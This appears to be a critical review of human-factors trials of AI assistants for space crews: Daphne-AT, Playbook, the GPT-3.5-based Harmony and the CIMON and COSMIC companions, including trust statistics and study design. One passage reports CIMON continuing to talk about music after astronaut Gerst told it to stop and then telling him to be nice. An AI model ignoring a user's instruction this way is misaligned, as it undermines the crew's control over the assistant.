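
| Possible method | Range | Neutral score | Meaning of 30.67 | Playbook's score |
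|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add all 12 answers, with negative ones reversed | 12 to 84 | 48 | Distrust | 71 |
| Add only the seven positive answers | 7 to 49 | 28 | Slightly above neutral | 38 |
| Subtract the negative total from the positive total | −28 to 44 | 8 | Strong trust | 31 |

The first method is unlikely, because Josan and colleagues also report that more than 70% of the laboratory participants considered Daphne-AT reliable and trustworthy. The other two are believable. One implies that people trusted Daphne-AT noticeably less than Playbook, and the other implies that they trusted the two about equally.

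Comparisons within the Daphne-AT trials are safer, provided that Josan scored everyone in the same way. People working alone scored 4.7 points lower in HERA than in the laboratory, but the standard errors give a 95% range of about −3 to 13 points for how much lower, so the data are compatible with no difference. Selva also said that trust was not significantly higher in the laboratory.

The higher score for groups in HERA is also hard to interpret. In the first mission, people worked alone before they worked as a group, so they had used the assistant for longer when they gave the group ratings. The group faults were harder, which may have made help more welcome. Crew members could also have influenced one another's opinions.

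Selva noticed that people started with different levels of trust in the assistant, but their trust tended to grow fairly quickly. A couple of commercial pilots were more reluctant than others to use it. At least one of them was also the mission commander and, as Selva recalled, felt responsible and wanted to keep control. This is only anecdotal evidence from two or so pilots, but their attitude resembles that of the fighter pilots who at first resisted automatic collision avoidance.

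### Trust in a tool that is easy to use

Playbook lets astronauts arrange their own working day, a job that flight controllers on the ground now do for them. The user makes the plan by dragging activities onto a timeline, and the software marks any that break a rule. In the NASA experiment, which researchers at the Ames Research Center ran remotely, 31 people each completed nine planning exercises. Some filled a nearly empty schedule with 24 activities, while others rearranged an existing schedule to fit in the most important ones.

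Marquez and colleagues found that trust was strongly linked to how people rated the experience of using the software. On a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.69 for attractiveness, 0.67 for dependability and 0.64 for efficiency. They found no significant link between trust and people's general tendency to trust automation, their confidence with touchscreens, their workload or their experience of planning. The participants were fairly similar in some of these respects, so the study could have missed a weak link.

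The researchers conclude that better usability may improve trust. This could be true, since a crew is unlikely to trust a tool they can't work out how to use. But participants filled in both questionnaires at the end of the session, and someone who had enjoyed it may have given high marks on both. The experiment also didn't compare an easy version of Playbook with an awkward one, so it can't show that ease of use caused the trust.

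Playbook behaved consistently throughout, so people had good reason to trust it. But trust correlated as strongly with attractiveness as with dependability, so designers have reason to check that a pleasant interface does not make errors harder to notice.

### A language model at a simulated Mars base

Harmony, a voice assistant based on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo, can attempt to answer almost anything, whereas Daphne-AT draws its answers from a small, carefully prepared store of information. Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in Space*, tested Harmony with seven analog astronauts who spent two weeks at the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah. There was one session before the mission and three during it, the last outdoors in heavy spacesuits.

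The researchers gave participants situations such as a crewmate's dislocated shoulder, a broken water supply or a wish to make pancakes from dried ingredients. Participants asked Harmony their own questions and rated its answers. They were satisfied with the first answer 71% of the time. On average, they rated the answers 3.72 out of 5 for quality and had about 66% confidence in them. They repeatedly doubted answers on subjects such as water purification and medicine, unless they had relevant expertise.

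The study cannot show whether this doubt was justified. Hilgers and colleagues recorded people's opinions of the answers but did not check whether the answers were correct, so the average confidence of 66% could have been too high or too low.

The study's results on trust also depend on how the questionnaire defined it. Scores for "trust", defined as confidence that the system keeps personal data safe, rose during the mission, while scores for "trustworthiness of content", defined as the accuracy of its information, fell. Participants could therefore become more comfortable about their privacy and less sure of the answers. They also felt less in control of Harmony, although all the average scores stayed positive.

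Hilgers and colleagues attribute the loss of control partly to answers that were too similar and always equally detailed. Experienced participants wanted short summaries, and less experienced ones needed more explanation. This supports one NASA respondent's request for an adjustable level of detail. The conditions at the base may also have contributed, but the cause is uncertain because the questions, location, equipment and participants' tiredness all changed between sessions.

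Harmony did not meet the wish for an assistant that works offline. The researchers had built a version that could run on a local computer, but for the mission they chose the online model because it was faster and gave more relevant answers. A crew on Mars would need an assistant that runs locally.

### Personality and companionship

Some designers want an assistant to keep a crew company as well as help with their work. CIMON, a ball-shaped robot with a simple face on a screen, was an early attempt. The German astronaut Alexander Gerst helped choose its face and voice, and first used it aboard the International Space Station in November 2018. During that session it kept talking about music after Gerst told it to stop, and later told him to be nice. The exchange was funny, but the same behaviour would be tiresome during a repair.

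Xygkou-Tsiamoulou, Covaci and colleagues (*COSMIC*, 2026) argue that CIMON and similar assistants have mainly been tools for following procedures and displaying technical data. Their own system, COSMIC, is meant to be a companion. It combines a language model with an animated face whose expression changes with the emotional tone of the conversation. It stores details of earlier conversations to refer back to, and can guide a meditation or talk someone through a practice spacewalk. The researchers designed it to leave the initiative to the user and do not offer it as a replacement for psychological care.

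The researchers plan to test COSMIC with up to 30 people at the LunAres Research Station, where crews live in simulated space missions. Each person would talk to COSMIC for at least 20 minutes a day over 14 days. The comparison data would come from earlier crews who had no such companion. Those crews may have differed in personality, mission or living conditions, so any difference in loneliness could have other causes. A stronger design would randomly assign crews either to talk to COSMIC or to spend 20 minutes a day on some other pleasant activity.

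So far there are only pilot results, without a comparison group.

| Pilot measure | Before the mission | After the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived stress | 18.4 | 17.0 |
| Loneliness | 40.4 | 36.6 |

Xygkou-Tsiamoulou and colleagues do not state how many people took part. Nearly all their averages for single questions, such as 2.20, 2.60 and 4.40, are multiples of 0.2, as they would be if five people gave whole-number ratings. In a group that small, one person having a good two weeks could account for much of the change. People may also feel less lonely after two weeks of living closely with crewmates, or less stressed because the mission is over.

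Participants had mixed opinions of COSMIC. They found it easy to understand, and "friendly" received the highest average rating of any description, at 4.40. But "warm" and "trustworthy" both averaged 2.20, below "creepy" at 2.60 and "weird" at 3.20. Ratings for excitement and originality were slightly negative. Overall, people seem to have found COSMIC polite and clear but did not warm to it, which fits the view of the spaceflight experts who preferred a neutral assistant. This is a fairer reading than that of Xygkou-Tsiamoulou and colleagues, who see signs that it is starting to work as a credible companion.

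There is hardly any other evidence to compare this with. Sharp, Kelson and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Reality and Artificial Intelligence as Psychological Countermeasures in Space*, searched for studies that used either technology to improve people's mood in space or similar isolation. The 19 that met their criteria all studied virtual reality rather than AI. Eight involved people living in isolation, such as crews in simulated missions. None of the 19 included astronauts as participants, although researchers on three projects took advice from astronauts or NASA staff.

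Their search ended in April 2024, before COSMIC. One of the virtual reality projects had planned to include an AI character that would talk to people and monitor their well-being, but its later publications do not explain how the researchers used it. Crews in the same project felt closer to family and friends when they exchanged messages in a virtual world than when they used ordinary methods. A companion that helps people keep in touch with home may therefore deserve as much study as one designed to be a friend.

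### The qualities the trials left untested

Selva said the assistant nearly always gave the right answer in the Daphne-AT trials, so they tested whether a dependable assistant helps but not what a crew does when it is wrong. A participant who followed it blindly would have done as well as one who checked every diagnosis, so the results cannot distinguish calibrated trust from excessive trust. His team later varied the assistant's accuracy and found that trust rose and fell with it. That is encouraging, though people who rate the assistant as less trustworthy after an error may still miss the next one.

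In *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* (2022), Dutta and colleagues had people solve faults in one session with only a diagnosis and in another with the reasons for it as well, and measured their performance, trust, workload and awareness. The HERA missions described here did not include this comparison, so they do not show whether a crew would still read the reasons after a month in isolation.

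The design of these assistants left authority with people, and the trials did not examine that arrangement. Daphne-AT gave advice while people carried out the repairs, Playbook's users did their own planning, and Harmony only answered questions. None of the assistants could seal a hatch or shut down a pump, so nobody had to override one in a hurry. The trials also did not test whether an assistant would report uncertainty, keep disagreeing with a mistaken commander, or stop objecting once the crew had decided.

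A future HERA mission could test several of these qualities together. Daphne-AT could give a wrong diagnosis in two of every ten scenarios, and researchers could count how often the crew rejected wrong diagnoses and correct ones. They could also show the assistant's confidence in only half of the scenarios. The crew would need to know beforehand that the assistant could be wrong, and to have the emergency chart within reach.
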